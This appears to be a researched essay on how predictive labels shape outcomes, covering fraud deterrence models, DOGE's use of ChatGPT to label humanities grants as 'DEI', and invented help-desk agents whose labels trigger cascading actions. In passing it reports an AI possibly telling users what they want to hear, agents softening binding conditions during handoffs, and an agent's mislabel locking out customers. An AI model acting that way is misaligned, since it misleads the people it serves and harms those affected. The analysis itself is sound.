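Economists and sociologists argued for much of the twentieth century about whether anyone could accurately predict events that respond to the prediction. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always be accurate in one important sense, calibration, even when people react to the forecasts. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen.

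But a calibrated forecast can be worthless. Perdomo describes an event whose real chance is always one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower if it is more, so no single forecast is right. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly above 50% is right on average and passes almost any statistical test of calibration. Yet these forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes, and their average squared error of 0.25 is close to the worst possible in this example.

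Forecasting 0% every time would reduce the error to 0.01, because the event would then happen only 1% of the time. Forecasting 100% every time would give the same error, because the event would then be almost certain. If the event is fraud, forecasting 0% nearly eliminates it and forecasting 100% leads nearly everyone to commit it, but a developer who measures only accuracy has no reason to prefer one forecast over the other.

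The more harmful of two models can even appear more accurate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two kinds of hospital model. One predicts which patients will soon be readmitted, so that staff can give them extra care. If the care works, the patients stay at home and the predictions look wrong. The other predicts which patients will die, and doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment from those with a poor outlook. Some patients who would otherwise have lived may then die, and their deaths count as correct predictions. A hospital that compared the two models by their track records could easily keep the more harmful one.

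### The case that labels deter

So far, labels have mostly made behaviour or records worse. Many officials would reply that people behave better when they expect to be caught. The urn model excludes this possibility because it assumes that patrols don't affect crime rates.

When crime responds to policing, the loop can slow down or reverse. *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) models police who try to maximize successful inspections and people who decide whether to commit crimes based partly on their chance of being inspected. If the police concentrate on one group, fewer of its members offend, inspections of that group succeed less often, and the police have a reason to look elsewhere. As long as the police inspect both groups, this tends to equalize the groups' crime rates. This depends on officers noticing that their success rate has fallen, and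 the patrol in Northside never noticed.

Penn and Patty (2025), in *Classification in Equilibrium*, work out when a label gives people a reason to behave well. Each person chooses whether to comply with a rule, such as reporting income honestly, and complying costs them an amount c. Software then sees a noisy signal of what they did and gives them a good or bad label. The good label is worth r more to them than the bad one. A person complies if

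c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR)

where TPR is the chance that someone who complies gets the good label, and FPR is the chance that someone who doesn't comply gets it anyway. Baird's agency leaves 95% of honest claims unflagged and 10% of fraudulent ones, so honesty improves a claimant's chances by 85 percentage points. That is a strong incentive, even though most of the agency's flags are wrong. Low precision and good deterrence can go together when fraud is rare.

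The formula also shows why harsher penalties can't make up for inaccurate labels. If honest and dishonest people are equally likely to get the bad label, the bracket is zero, and no penalty deters anyone, however severe. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) reaches the same result, that people in this case comply only as much as they would without the classifier. Pasco's list probably came close to this case for the people already on it. If deputies keep visiting a teenager whether or not he stays out of trouble, the visits give him no reason to do so.

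Penn and Patty show that a designer who wants only accuracy may prefer to discourage compliance. In one of their examples, 16% of people would comply without any incentive. The best rule of the usual kind, which rewards high signals, raises compliance to 91% and classifies 85% of people correctly. A reversed rule, which rewards only people with very low signals, cuts compliance to 7% and classifies 87% correctly. So few people comply under the reversed rule that the software can call almost everybody non-compliant and usually be right, although this is unfair to nearly everyone who does comply.

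No agency is likely to adopt such a rule openly. The example matters more as a warning about automated optimization, because software that searches for the most accurate rule would not reject one for being embarrassing. In *Classification algorithms and social outcomes*, a summary of a related article, Penn and Patty add that an accuracy-maximizing algorithm can encourage one group to obey the law while discouraging another. The groups' behaviour would then diverge, and the resulting statistics would seem to justify treating them differently.

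A different goal can prevent this. A designer who gives the good label only to people who are sufficiently likely to have complied never gains by discouraging compliance. Neither does a designer who would rather a person had complied, whatever label that person gets, as long as the designer doesn't prefer wrong labels to right ones both for people who complied and for people who didn't.

People can also fake the signal, for example by keeping an old bank account open just for benefit claims. In another of Penn and Patty's examples, 35% of people cheat this way under the best single threshold. A rule that penalizes only a middle band of signals cuts that to 21% and is slightly more accurate, though it rewards some people with very low signals.

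The case for deterrence assumes that the designer announces the rule first and keeps to it, and that people know how the rule works, what they would give up by complying, and how often the software makes mistakes. It also assumes that each person then makes one choice, that the signal reflects that choice, and that a higher signal always means the person is more likely to have complied.

These assumptions fit a speed camera better than a police list. Drivers know the limit, and the camera measures what they are doing now. The people on Chicago's list couldn't undo an old arrest alongside someone who was later killed. DWP's claimants know the department checks for fraud and can respond to that, but the department doesn't tell them which facts raise a score, so they can't respond to the model as precisely as the formula requires.

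An agency could find out whether its labels deter fraud or just lead it to record more fraud by thoroughly checking a random sample of claims every year. If fraud in the sample falls after the agency starts using a model to label claims, the labels may be deterring fraud, though the agency would still have to rule out other causes. If fraud in the sample stays level while the agency finds more and more in flagged claims, it is probably finding more because it checks those claims more closely. For crime, surveys that ask people whether they have been victims can provide a similar check, because the answers don't depend on where police patrol.

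## Language models and agents whose outputs start procedures

To build a fraud classifier, an agency used to need past cases with known outcomes, someone to train a model on them, and usually a test before launch. Now one employee can make a classifier by typing a question. Suppose a caseworker at Colin Baird's agency pastes 5,000 claimants' written statements into a chatbot and asks about each one, "Does this suggest fraud? Answer yes or no." She has built a classifier in a few minutes, though she may not think of it as one.

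The word "suggest" sets her classifier's threshold, although nobody chose a number. If she had written "prove", the chatbot would probably have returned fewer yeses, and "relate in any way to" would have produced many more. She also hasn't told it what fraud means, so it may count an honest mistake about a start date as fraud. She doesn't know how often it is wrong, and she isn't required to find out. It would take little work to check 100 randomly chosen yeses by hand, which would give the precision to within about ten percentage points.

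A yes or no also fits into a database field. If the payment software already puts a hold on any claim marked "yes" under "fraud risk", a question she thought up that morning can stop payments by the afternoon.

American officials used a classifier of this kind in March 2025 to help choose which humanities grants to cancel. The grantees sued, so court papers document what the officials asked, what the model returned and what happened next.

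### One question about 1,162 grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds work such as history books, archives and museum exhibitions. Outside experts, NEH staff and a national council normally review an application before the chair decides on it. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) reconstructs how NEH grants were cancelled, using emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. One official with about two decades at the agency could recall only "a couple" of earlier cancellations, and the examples he remembered involved recipients who had broken their grant terms.

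In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion", environmental justice and "gender ideology". Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as having a high, medium, low or N/A connection to these subjects, but a rating did not by itself cancel a grant.

On 12 March two men from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the president's new cost-cutting unit, met leaders of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh were in their twenties and had no experience of government, grant-making or the humanities. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay", "immigrants" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". According to the *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs'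 Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief by the American Council of Learned Societies and other plaintiffs, his search terms didn't include "white" or "heterosexual". Fox testified that he later discarded this list.

The next day NEH sent the two men its staff ratings. Fox accepted the grants that staff had flagged and turned to those rated N/A. He submitted 1,162 short descriptions to ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The reply had to be under 120 characters and begin with "Yes" or "No", followed by an explanation.

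Fox gave ChatGPT no definition of DEI and testified that he didn't know how it interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications or looked at the projects' websites. Cavanaugh considered the spreadsheet descriptions thorough enough.

### Why the two ratings disagreed

Staff had rated how strongly each grant promoted DEI, on a scale that distinguished weak connections from strong ones. ChatGPT had to classify each grant by whether it related to DEI "at all", with only two possible answers. Under that wording, a project with one sentence about women and a project entirely about racial equality both qualify for a "Yes".

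Even so, some of the answers are hard to defend. ChatGPT returned "Yes" for a whaling museum's new pavilion because the description mentioned an "inclusive" experience. It also returned "Yes" for repairs to a Dutch colonial house in Albany, a scholarly edition of ancient Roman laws, and the digitization of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979. A history of how the plastics industry lobbied American cities got a "Yes" too, with an explanation that only summarized the project and added "#DEI".

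The classifier gave different labels to two projects about veterans. It labelled a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans "Yes" because the project would recognize their contributions, and a reading programme involving veterans in West Texas "No" because the project was about veterans.

The wording of the question is enough to explain much of the result. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that DOGE wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please the user. That is possible, but the question didn't indicate which answer DOGE wanted, and ChatGPT apparently answered "No" for hundreds of grants. It may also have mattered that the answer had to come before the explanation. Language models produce text in order, so unless ChatGPT had reasoned about the grant beforehand, the explanation could not have affected the answer.

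The court papers contain no separate count of ChatGPT's "Yes" answers. Fox merged them with the staff ratings into one list of 1,057 "DEI" grants, the figure the judge used. A rough estimate is possible. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared about 40, a total of around 1,517. If the 1,162 descriptions that Fox submitted covered exactly the grants rated N/A, staff had flagged the other 355. ChatGPT would then have supplied about 700 of the 1,057 labels, answering "Yes" for roughly 60% of the grants that staff had considered unrelated to DEI.

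Given that much disagreement, no one should have used the answers without checking them. But the disagreement can't be treated as an error rate without a settled meaning of "DEI", and according to ACLS, the president's orders didn't define the term either. Someone who thinks any project about a minority group counts as DEI would find far fewer mistakes than the NEH staff would.

Fox could have tested his question before relying on it. He had staff ratings for the same set of grants, so he could have tried the question on some grants that staff had rated "high" and some they had rated N/A, then looked at where the answers differed. Instead he used the classifier only on grants where staff had found nothing, so any "Yes" would contradict them.

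### What the label did to the grants

Fox's spreadsheet had a column headed "DEI Rationale". For grants that staff had flagged, the column contained a note that NEH had identified DEI involvement. For the others, it contained ChatGPT's explanation, copied word for word, with no mention of ChatGPT.

Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chair, received the spreadsheet without knowing where those explanations came from. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that the grants rated N/A were harmless. He recommended continuing any project whose rationale clearly showed no DEI component, but added that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the recommendation. When lawyers later showed McDonald some of the explanations, he said that several didn't support the label. In one, ChatGPT had described a plan to digitize antique medical books with movable flaps as "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts".

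McDonald could see that an explanation was poor, but not that a chatbot had written it without a definition to work from. Knowing this would have given him a much stronger reason to object to the whole column.

DOGE then cancelled nearly everything, including grants without the label.

| | Cancelled | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "DEI" | 1,057 | 0 |
| Not labelled "DEI" | about 420 | about 40 |

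Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI couldn't be on the list of grants to keep. So the label made cancellation certain, but DOGE also cancelled about 91% of the grants without it. If ChatGPT had returned "No" for the roughly 700 grants it labeled as DEI, and DOGE had kept about 9% of them too, only about 60 would have survived. The number might have been even lower, since the grants DOGE kept were largely archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

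The officials' purpose therefore explains most of the cancellations better than the model does. On the day he first met NEH's leaders, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a spreadsheet called "Biden Grants" and suggested that the government could take back the unspent money. McDonald understood that DOGE wanted "a clean slate". According to another NEH official, Fox and Cavanaugh made clear over time that they were looking for any grant that didn't fit the new administration's priorities, whether or not it concerned DEI.

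This estimate assumes that DOGE would have treated the unlabelled grants the same way if there had been 700 more of them, which may not be true. Officials who have already cancelled 1,057 grants may find the last few hundred easier to cancel, and the labels gave them a reason they could cite. In May DOGE posted on X that NEH's future grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes".

Fox sent most of the notices on 2 April from an email address outside NEH's system. They carried McDonald's name as a signature, but McDonald hadn't typed it. One version of the letter referred to the president's agenda and to unspecified "reasonable causes", without mentioning DEI or ChatGPT. Nobody had told the whaling museum that DEI was the issue, so it couldn't have replied that a whale skeleton has little to do with DEI.

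The grants were worth over $100 million, and some recipients had arranged their work around them. According to their complaint, NEH had required the writer Elizabeth Kadetsky to take a year's leave from her university job and had barred the historian Benjamin Holtzman from teaching during his grant. DOGE ended Holtzman's grant before he had received all the money. Lee Jasperse lost an entire fellowship that depended on $30,000 from NEH.

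### Whose classification was it?

On 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the grantees. She held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because DOGE had penalized grantees for views it associated with DEI and for a perceived connection with the Biden administration. She also held that they violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because DOGE had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to cancel. Finally, she held that DOGE had exceeded its powers, because Congress had given it no authority over NEH grants.

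The government argued that a newly elected administration may set its own priorities and doesn't have to subsidize every kind of speech. The judge agreed that an administration may pursue lawful priorities for future grants. But she held that officials could not cancel existing grants because they disliked the ideas in them, especially when Congress had told NEH to support work reflecting the country's diversity.

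The government also suggested that any discrimination in the labels came from ChatGPT. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step". McMahon rejected this and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and set the criterion. Fox then copied the answers into the lists he used to select grants. Neither he nor the government could name a case in which he had reviewed ChatGPT's explanation, disagreed with it and spared the grant.

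Her general rule is that AI-generated classifications count as the government's own under the Constitution when it adopts them in official actions. This fits the view that a model that completes an agency's declaration uses authority that officials lent it, so those officials can't disown the result.

ChatGPT's explanations became some of the strongest evidence against the government. The judge found that in hundreds of cases they showed a grant had received its label solely because it involved a particular race, sex or other protected trait. One of these grants was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre of 1873, in which white attackers killed Black Americans. Fox testified that he agreed with the label because the film was "focused on a singular race".

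A language model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer, but that hardly affects this ruling, because the officials had adopted ChatGPT's explanations as their own and Fox had defended several under oath. If Fox had asked only for "Yes" or "No", the grantees would have had much less to show the judge.

The judge also found that the accuracy of the labels didn't matter to the grantees' claims: "Once that label attached, the grant was marked for termination." Canceling a grant because of a correct "DEI" label would have been just as unlawful. Better classification would therefore have saved at most the grants involving the Roman laws and the whale skeleton, and the main violation would have remained.

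The ruling doesn't forbid agencies from using language models. Fox's keyword list, which needed no AI, was also part of the equal protection violation, and a handwritten list based on the same criteria would presumably have failed. The ruling also doesn't directly bind private companies, because these constitutional limits apply to the government.

Without the lawsuit, the grantees might never have learned that ChatGPT was used. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, and none mentioned generative AI. After the judge ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the question put to ChatGPT and its answers.

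The judge ordered the government to rescind the cancellations and barred it from giving the money to anyone else, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the case was still open in late August. ACLS (2026) told grantees to keep filing their reinstatement paperwork because the government had to comply with the ruling during the appeal.

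### When software carries the answer

In the grants case, Fox pasted the answers into a spreadsheet, compiled the lists and sent the letters. Software can now do all of this. With n8n, a tool for connecting applications, a company can send each incoming email to a language model and use the answer to update a customer record automatically, which may start another process.

In a 2026 survey of n8n workflows, model outputs mostly triggered actions without an explicit human step in between. This is useful evidence of how people build such systems because it comes from the workflows themselves rather than from companies' answers about whether they keep a "human in the loop".

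The absence of human mediation in a workflow is weak evidence of danger. An action taken without it can be as minor as filing a newsletter in the wrong folder or as serious as cancelling a customer's insurance. Someone may also check the results afterwards, outside the workflow. And the workflow's design doesn't show how often the model is wrong, or what happened to anyone when it was.

An explicit human step might not have helped much. A diagram of the grants process would have shown a person at every stage, including an agency head who received the list before the letters went out. He lacked the most important fact about the labels, and the people who wanted the cancellations could overrule him. So the survey can identify workflows with no person between the model and the action, but not those where the person makes no difference.

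### A ticket marked "data breach"

Unlike a fixed workflow, an agent chooses which tool to use and what to enter. In an invented example, a company that sells accounting software uses an agent to sort messages to its help desk. A customer writes, "I can see another firm's invoices in my account." The agent opens the ticket and must categorize it as "billing", "login problem", "software fault" or "data breach". It picks "data breach", which is a reasonable choice.

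The agent fills in a field with no indication that other software monitors that field, or that different departments have attached their own rules to it over the years.

| What the category may start | Who bears the cost if the label is wrong | Does changing the category back undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| A call to the security engineer on duty | The engineer | No, but the cost is small |
| Restricted access to the ticket | The customer, whose support contact can no longer open it | Perhaps |
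| A lock on every account named in the ticket | Those customers | Only if another rule unlocks them |
| A stop on deleting related records | People whose data the company should have deleted | Only if the company lifts the stop |
| A countdown for telling the regulator | Legal staff | Perhaps |
| An email warning customers about their data | Everyone who receives it | No |

Suppose the invoices belong to the customer's own subsidiary, which had recently changed its name, and there was no breach. By the time someone realizes this, the company may have locked two firms out of their accounts on payday and sent a worrying email to several hundred others. If the agent then corrects the category to "billing", the change may trigger the rules for billing tickets as well.

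The agent could have access to the customer's message, the category names and perhaps the company's definitions of them. After the change, it would typically receive a message confirming the update. It would have no information about the locks or the email unless it could read the rules or searched other records for their effects. The confirmation would be accurate, since the update succeeded, so it would give the agent no obvious reason to search.

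Under the GDPR, a company generally has 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the regulator after becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. An agent that labels a message as a data breach can start the company's own countdown even if no breach has occurred. If there was a breach, lawyers could argue about whether the company became aware of it when the agent chose the label or only when a person had looked into the message.

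*World of Workflows* (2026) studies agents in a simulated company system with more than 4,000 business rules, where one update to a record can set off further changes that the agent doesn't see. A simulation suits this research because researchers can compare every record before and after an action, which they could rarely do in a real company, and because an agent's mistakes can't lock real customers out of their accounts.

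For the same reason, the simulation can't show how much harm such changes cause. It records a wrong entry that staff would notice within a minute the same way as one that would leave somebody unpaid for a month. It also can't show how many real companies have rules this tangled, or how many let an agent edit the fields that matter most.

A new employee at the help desk wouldn't know all the rules either, but she would probably get an angry phone call after the first mistaken lock and be more careful about using the label "data breach". An agent that starts each ticket with no memory of earlier ones could repeat the mistake all night.

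Being more cautious can also cause harm. If the agent had chosen "billing" and the breach was real, strangers might have gone on reading the firm's invoices for days. As with Baird's fraud label, one category starts actions that require different degrees of certainty, from waking an engineer to alarming customers, so no single level of caution suits them all.

### Conditions that soften on the way

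As a safeguard, the company could have the agent attach a condition to the ticket, such as "Do not email customers until security confirms that data was exposed." The condition protects customers only if it reaches the person or software that would send the email. In many systems, one agent reads the message, another summarizes the case and a third carries out the next step, so the condition can be lost along the way.

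A 2026 study of handoffs between agents found that binding conditions weakened into suggestions as agents passed them on. In the invented company, the first agent prohibited contacting customers before security confirmation, but the second might summarize this as "Security confirmation recommended before contacting customers." The third agent, which has instructions to contact affected customers promptly, could then weigh that recommendation against speed.

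The meaning of the Dutch tax authority's 1x1 tick changed in the other direction, from possible fraud to proven fraud. In both cases the next party had more reason to act than the original writer intended, because an accusation no longer appeared uncertain or a restriction no longer appeared binding. A summary can therefore be dangerous even if it contains no false statement about the customer.

The more handoffs there are, the more likely the condition is to be lost. If each handoff had a 90% chance of preserving it, it would remain after five handoffs only 59% of the time. The 90% is a made-up figure, and the calculation assumes that the handoffs are independent and that no later agent goes back to the original ticket.

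The handoff study examines what happens to the instructions but doesn't measure the effects on customers. A weakened condition does no harm if the next agent follows it anyway, or if the software won't send the email without separate approval from security. To find out how often customers are harmed, a company would have to keep the original condition and each later version, record which actions followed, and ask customers how the mistaken lock or email affected them.

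## How the design of a label changes the harm it can do

Someone at the company wrote the list of four categories the help-desk agent could choose from. If the list had included "possible data exposure, not confirmed", the agent could have picked that instead, and the company could have set it to trigger only a call to the security engineer. The agent's mistake would then have done much less harm, even if the agent were no better at reading messages.

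When an organization designs a label, it picks the name and the number of alternatives. It also decides whether to show a number with the label, allow "don't know", record the label's source, set an expiry date, restrict its uses and tie it to an action. Researchers have measured how a few of these choices affect real decisions, but the case for others rests mainly on proposals and on what went wrong without them.

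### Accusation, observation or next step

Colin Baird's file could contain an accusation ("suspected fraud"), an observation ("address shared with two other claimants") or a next step ("ask for tenancy agreement"). A caseworker can't check the accusation until she knows what it is based on, but she can check the observation with one phone call, and its truth doesn't depend on whether Baird is honest. The next step is the quickest to follow, but it leaves out the reason, and whoever wrote it has already decided what action the prediction justifies. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*, an article about bail algorithms, describes recommendations as "a normative mapping from prediction to action".

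The best evidence on how recommending a next step affects decisions is still Albright's Kentucky bail study. Albright now estimates that a lenient recommendation increases lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. But the study compared cases with and without a recommendation, so it can't show whether a label worded as an accusation does more harm than one worded as an observation. An agency could test that by giving caseworkers identical files with differently worded labels.

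People can also read a recommendation into a label that only makes a prediction. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often interpret a high risk score as a recommendation to intervene, although it predicts only what will happen without an intervention. Suppose two families each have a 40% chance of falling behind on rent, and a caseworker's help would cut that to 10% for the first family but make no difference to the second. Both families are high risk, but only the first is worth visiting. Imai and colleagues propose a score that can also account for what would happen with an intervention. In their own trial of a pretrial risk score, using it led to substantively different conclusions about which policies work well.

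Observations also have drawbacks. They can show dishonest claimants which facts attract attention, and a shared address recorded under the heading "fraud indicators" is still an accusation.

### Categories and the numbers beside them

A single risk label can cover very different scores. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes a risk profile for student grants that calculated scores by multiplying a factor for the student's type of education by the sum of two others, which depended on age and distance from the parents' home. "High", "medium" and "low" risk each covered 20 points, but "very high risk" ran from 80 to 180, so two students with that label could have scores 100 points apart.

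A student's type of education could decide their risk category. The score was multiplied by 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education and by 1.0 for higher professional education. If the other factors added up to 70 for two students, the vocational student scored 84 ("very high") and the other scored 70 ("high"). Staff could not tell from the label alone that the type of education had made the difference. The scheme had a separate category, "unknown risk", for a score of 0, so staff had no reason to mistake that score for "very low".

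A category is worth having if the organization would treat its cases differently. In the earlier invented example, a letter was justified above a 10% chance of fraud, a suspension above 60% and a penalty above 95%. Baird's agency therefore needs four categories, including one for no action. A fifth would create another boundary with nearly identical people on either side, without changing what happened to any of them.

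Giving a label too few possible values also causes problems. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured these for AI agents in *READY or Not*. They gave 16 systems 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system returned a verdict and its confidence in it. Cases below a confidence threshold would go to a clinician, and the researchers looked for the threshold that required the least review while keeping the combined result at least 76% correct.

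Two systems with almost the same accuracy needed different amounts of clinician review. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and needed review of 39.2% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time and needed review of only 29.6%, because its confidence values better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 70.9% of the time but used only five different confidence values. No threshold among them met the requirement, so a clinician had to review every case.

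Showing people a number beside the category may help them interpret the category. In the child-protection trial by Grimon and Mills, the screen displayed the highest score among the children in a referral, with a chart of how often children at each score had entered foster care within two years. But the trial compared teams that had the whole tool with teams that didn't, so it can't show how much the chart contributed.

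*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) provides weaker evidence. It reanalysed an experiment on predicting re-arrest, in which participants who gave probabilities performed better than those who made yes-or-no decisions. The paper warns that this comparison can mislead, because no fixed rule linked people's probabilities to their decisions. The result also concerns the answers people gave rather than the labels they read.

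A wrong number can do more harm than no number because it looks precise. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) describes a system that forecasts the outcomes of business deals. In one group of cases, it predicted a 2% chance, but the outcome occurred 9% of the time. Wu therefore uses the scores only to rank cases. The system stores the raw scores so that staff can move a threshold later without rebuilding anything. Baird's agency should also store raw scores, but it should show caseworkers a probability only if it has checked it against a random sample of claims.

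### Letting a system answer "don't know"

Besides "yes" and "no", the systems could answer that the record lacked the necessary data or that the case was medically ambiguous. One of these two verdicts was correct in a fifth of the patient audits, but the systems were often wrong when they chose one.

| Verdict given | Correct | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 86% | 89% |
| No | 66% | 89% |
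| Indeterminate: lack of data | 54% | 84% |
| Indeterminate: medically ambiguous | 34% | 80% |

Chatrath and colleagues favour one confidence threshold for every verdict, rather than a higher threshold for ambiguous verdicts or a rule that sends them all to a clinician. They argue that "medically ambiguous" can be the correct answer, so it shouldn't be treated as a request for help. Confidence also helps distinguish correct from incorrect verdicts of the same kind. If one of each is picked at random, the correct one has the higher confidence about 61% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A rule that always reviews indeterminate verdicts also depends on those verdicts staying unreliable, but includes no way to detect a change.

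These points are reasonable, but 80% confidence still doesn't mean the same thing for every verdict. Chatrath and colleagues tested the alternative of sending all indeterminate verdicts to review, along with other low-confidence cases, which they expected to waste clinicians' time. It required review of 48.9% of cases on average, compared with 53.0% for the single threshold. They acknowledge that a system using both signals would do better than either alone, and their results support that claim more strongly than they support the single threshold.

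The review figures also assume that clinicians resolve 90% of the cases they receive, a rate nobody measured. If clinicians resolved only 80%, the single threshold would require reviewing 76% of cases on average.

A "cannot determine" label protects Baird only if it has its own procedure. If his agency holds payment on every claim with that label, he is no better off than under "suspected fraud". The agency also needs enough staff to resolve these claims, or they will pile up.

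### Keeping the evidence separate from the verdict

Wu's system for explaining why deals were won or lost has a language model read each source separately, whereas developers often give the model all the documents about a case at once and ask for a conclusion. For each source, the system records a proposed explanation, a reliability grade, the reasons and where the evidence came from. A fixed calculation then combines these records, and the result can be "no conclusion".

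One advantage of this separation is that checks that found nothing can count as evidence. In an example from Wu, the starting probability is 20%, and each check fires in 90% of the cases where the label is true and 20% of the others. If two out of three checks fire, the probability is 39%. If two out of six fire, it is about 0.1%. A rule that only counts warnings treats the two cases alike. (Wu's own running system still uses a rule of this kind, with weights.)

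It also helps to know when several entries have the same origin. Wu proposes multiplying the weight of each of n related entries by

1 ÷ (1 + ρ(n − 1))

where ρ measures how closely they agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. Suppose the agency, the council and a housing office all hold copies of the same suspicion about Baird. Then ρ is close to 1 and each copy counts for a third, so together they count as one source. Wu hasn't tested this discount, and an agency could apply it only if it had recorded where each entry came from.

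The evidence that reading sources separately improves the verdict is weak. When the system read sources separately, about 82% of the explanations it gave were correct, compared with 65% when it read everything at once. But it found only 46% of the correct explanations, down from 61%. Only 33 test cases remained after filtering, far too few to settle the question. The filter also removed every case where "not determinable" was the right answer, so the test can't measure what abstention contributes.

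Wu's system marks each value it writes as machine-generated, links it to its sources and never overwrites a human entry. A similar mark on ChatGPT's explanations would have helped the acting chair of the humanities endowment. But Wu has not studied how the outputs affect people's decisions, and acknowledges that users may treat the flags as verdicts. The system can also override a person's choice by filling in a field they left empty on purpose.

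*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for documenting what an AI agent may do, uses a more detailed scheme. Each important field shows whether someone measured the information, checked it against the system's settings, took it from a document or vouched for it personally, or whether it is absent. In Baird's file, the scheme would show that the shared address came from agency records, that Baird himself reported the landlord's conversion of the house, and that the tenancy agreement was absent, so a caseworker could see what to ask for.

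### Expiry dates and permitted uses

Some observations go out of date just because time passes. Baird's bank account was three weeks old when he applied, but six months later the label "new bank account" would be misleading. An expiry date removes the label unless someone reviews it.

In Hsu and colleagues' examples, a profile lapses after a month or after any important change to the agent, whichever comes first. They also mention a stricter version that lapses automatically after a set number of days unless someone renews it. For a fraud label, automatic expiry matters more than the exact date. Staff almost never deleted entries from the Dutch benefits department's fraud register, so a rule that relies on someone remembering to delete them may achieve little.

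Automatic expiry can also let a well-founded suspicion lapse because staff are too busy to renew it. If staff can renew a hundred labels with one click, most will probably survive unexamined, so each renewal should require a reason. Every copy of a label needs the same expiry date, or the label will disappear from the agency's file but remain in the council's.

Restricting how a label can be used addresses the problem Baird had with the council. In one of Hsu and colleagues' examples, an agent that examines alerts about possible financial crime is allowed to read transactions, draft a report and recommend an outcome, but not to close the case, freeze an account, contact the customer or share customer data outside the case. Baird's agency could likewise let staff use his label to decide which documents to request, but forbid its use in decisions about tax debts or housing.

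A written restriction is easy to lose when someone summarizes the file, so it works better if the council's software can't open the field. But that could also stop agencies from sharing information about an organized fraud, so they would need a way to request an exception. The scheme for AI agents is a working draft that will next be tried on real deployments. It offers no evidence yet on whether expiry dates or permitted uses reduce harm to labeled people.

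### How tightly to bind the label to an action

Hsu and colleagues grade twelve classes of action by how easily someone can undo them. The table pairs some of their grades with examples from a fraud case.

| Action | Their grade | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Draft or recommend | Fully reversible | Suggest a document request |
| Write an internal note | Reversible | Record "suspected fraud" |
| Place a hold | Partially reversible | Stop Baird's payment |
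| Contact an outsider | Hard to reverse | Ask an employer about him |
| Move funds | Irreversible | Take money from his account |
| Make an official filing | Irreversible, with legal effect | Report him to a regulator |

The grades are a useful starting point for deciding which actions a label may start without human approval, but they describe the action rather than its effect on the person. An agency can lift a hold in seconds, but that doesn't reverse an eviction the hold caused. The Dutch 1x1 tick was only an internal note, yet it could lead to the refusal of a repayment plan. An organization should therefore grade a label by the most serious action anyone takes because of it.

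The profiles do take account of reviewers' habits. An agent counts as having human approval for each important action only if the logs show that reviewers take time, edit some proposals and reject others. If reviewers approve everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues classify the agent as more autonomous, even if its settings require approval.

Making a label optional also has drawbacks. In Virginia, as in Kentucky, the American Constitution Society found that risk tools recommending less incarceration hardly changed incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. An optional label protects people from bad recommendations but may also deprive them of good ones, and their treatment depends on which judge they get.

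### Severity as a design choice

Most research on fair classification takes the consequences of a label as given and focuses on improving the classifier. Penn and Patty, in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, treat the severity of those consequences as something an institution also designs. For example, it can change the size of a fine or benefit as well as the rule that decides who gets it.

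Two standards of fairness are known to conflict. One requires that people who behave alike have the same chance of a good label, whatever their group. The other requires that a good label be equally reliable evidence of good behaviour in every group. An imperfect classifier generally can't meet both if one group follows the rules more often than another.

How often people follow the rules depends partly on what they gain by doing so. Penn and Patty propose first equalizing the classifier's error rates across two groups, if necessary by deciding some cases at random. The institution then adjusts the consequences of the label until both groups comply equally often. Error rates and compliance are now equal, but the same label may have different consequences for each group.

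The table summarizes their three examples. Compliance takes more effort for some groups than for others, for instance because people with irregular work have more income changes to report.

| Group B's costs compared with group A's | Comply without incentives (A, B) | Consequences that equalize compliance | Comply afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher throughout | 50%, 16% | None for A, a reward for B | 50% in both |
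| Higher on average, less varied | 50%, 16% | The same reward for both | 84% in both |
| Lower on average, less varied | 50%, 84% | The same penalty for complying | 16% in both |

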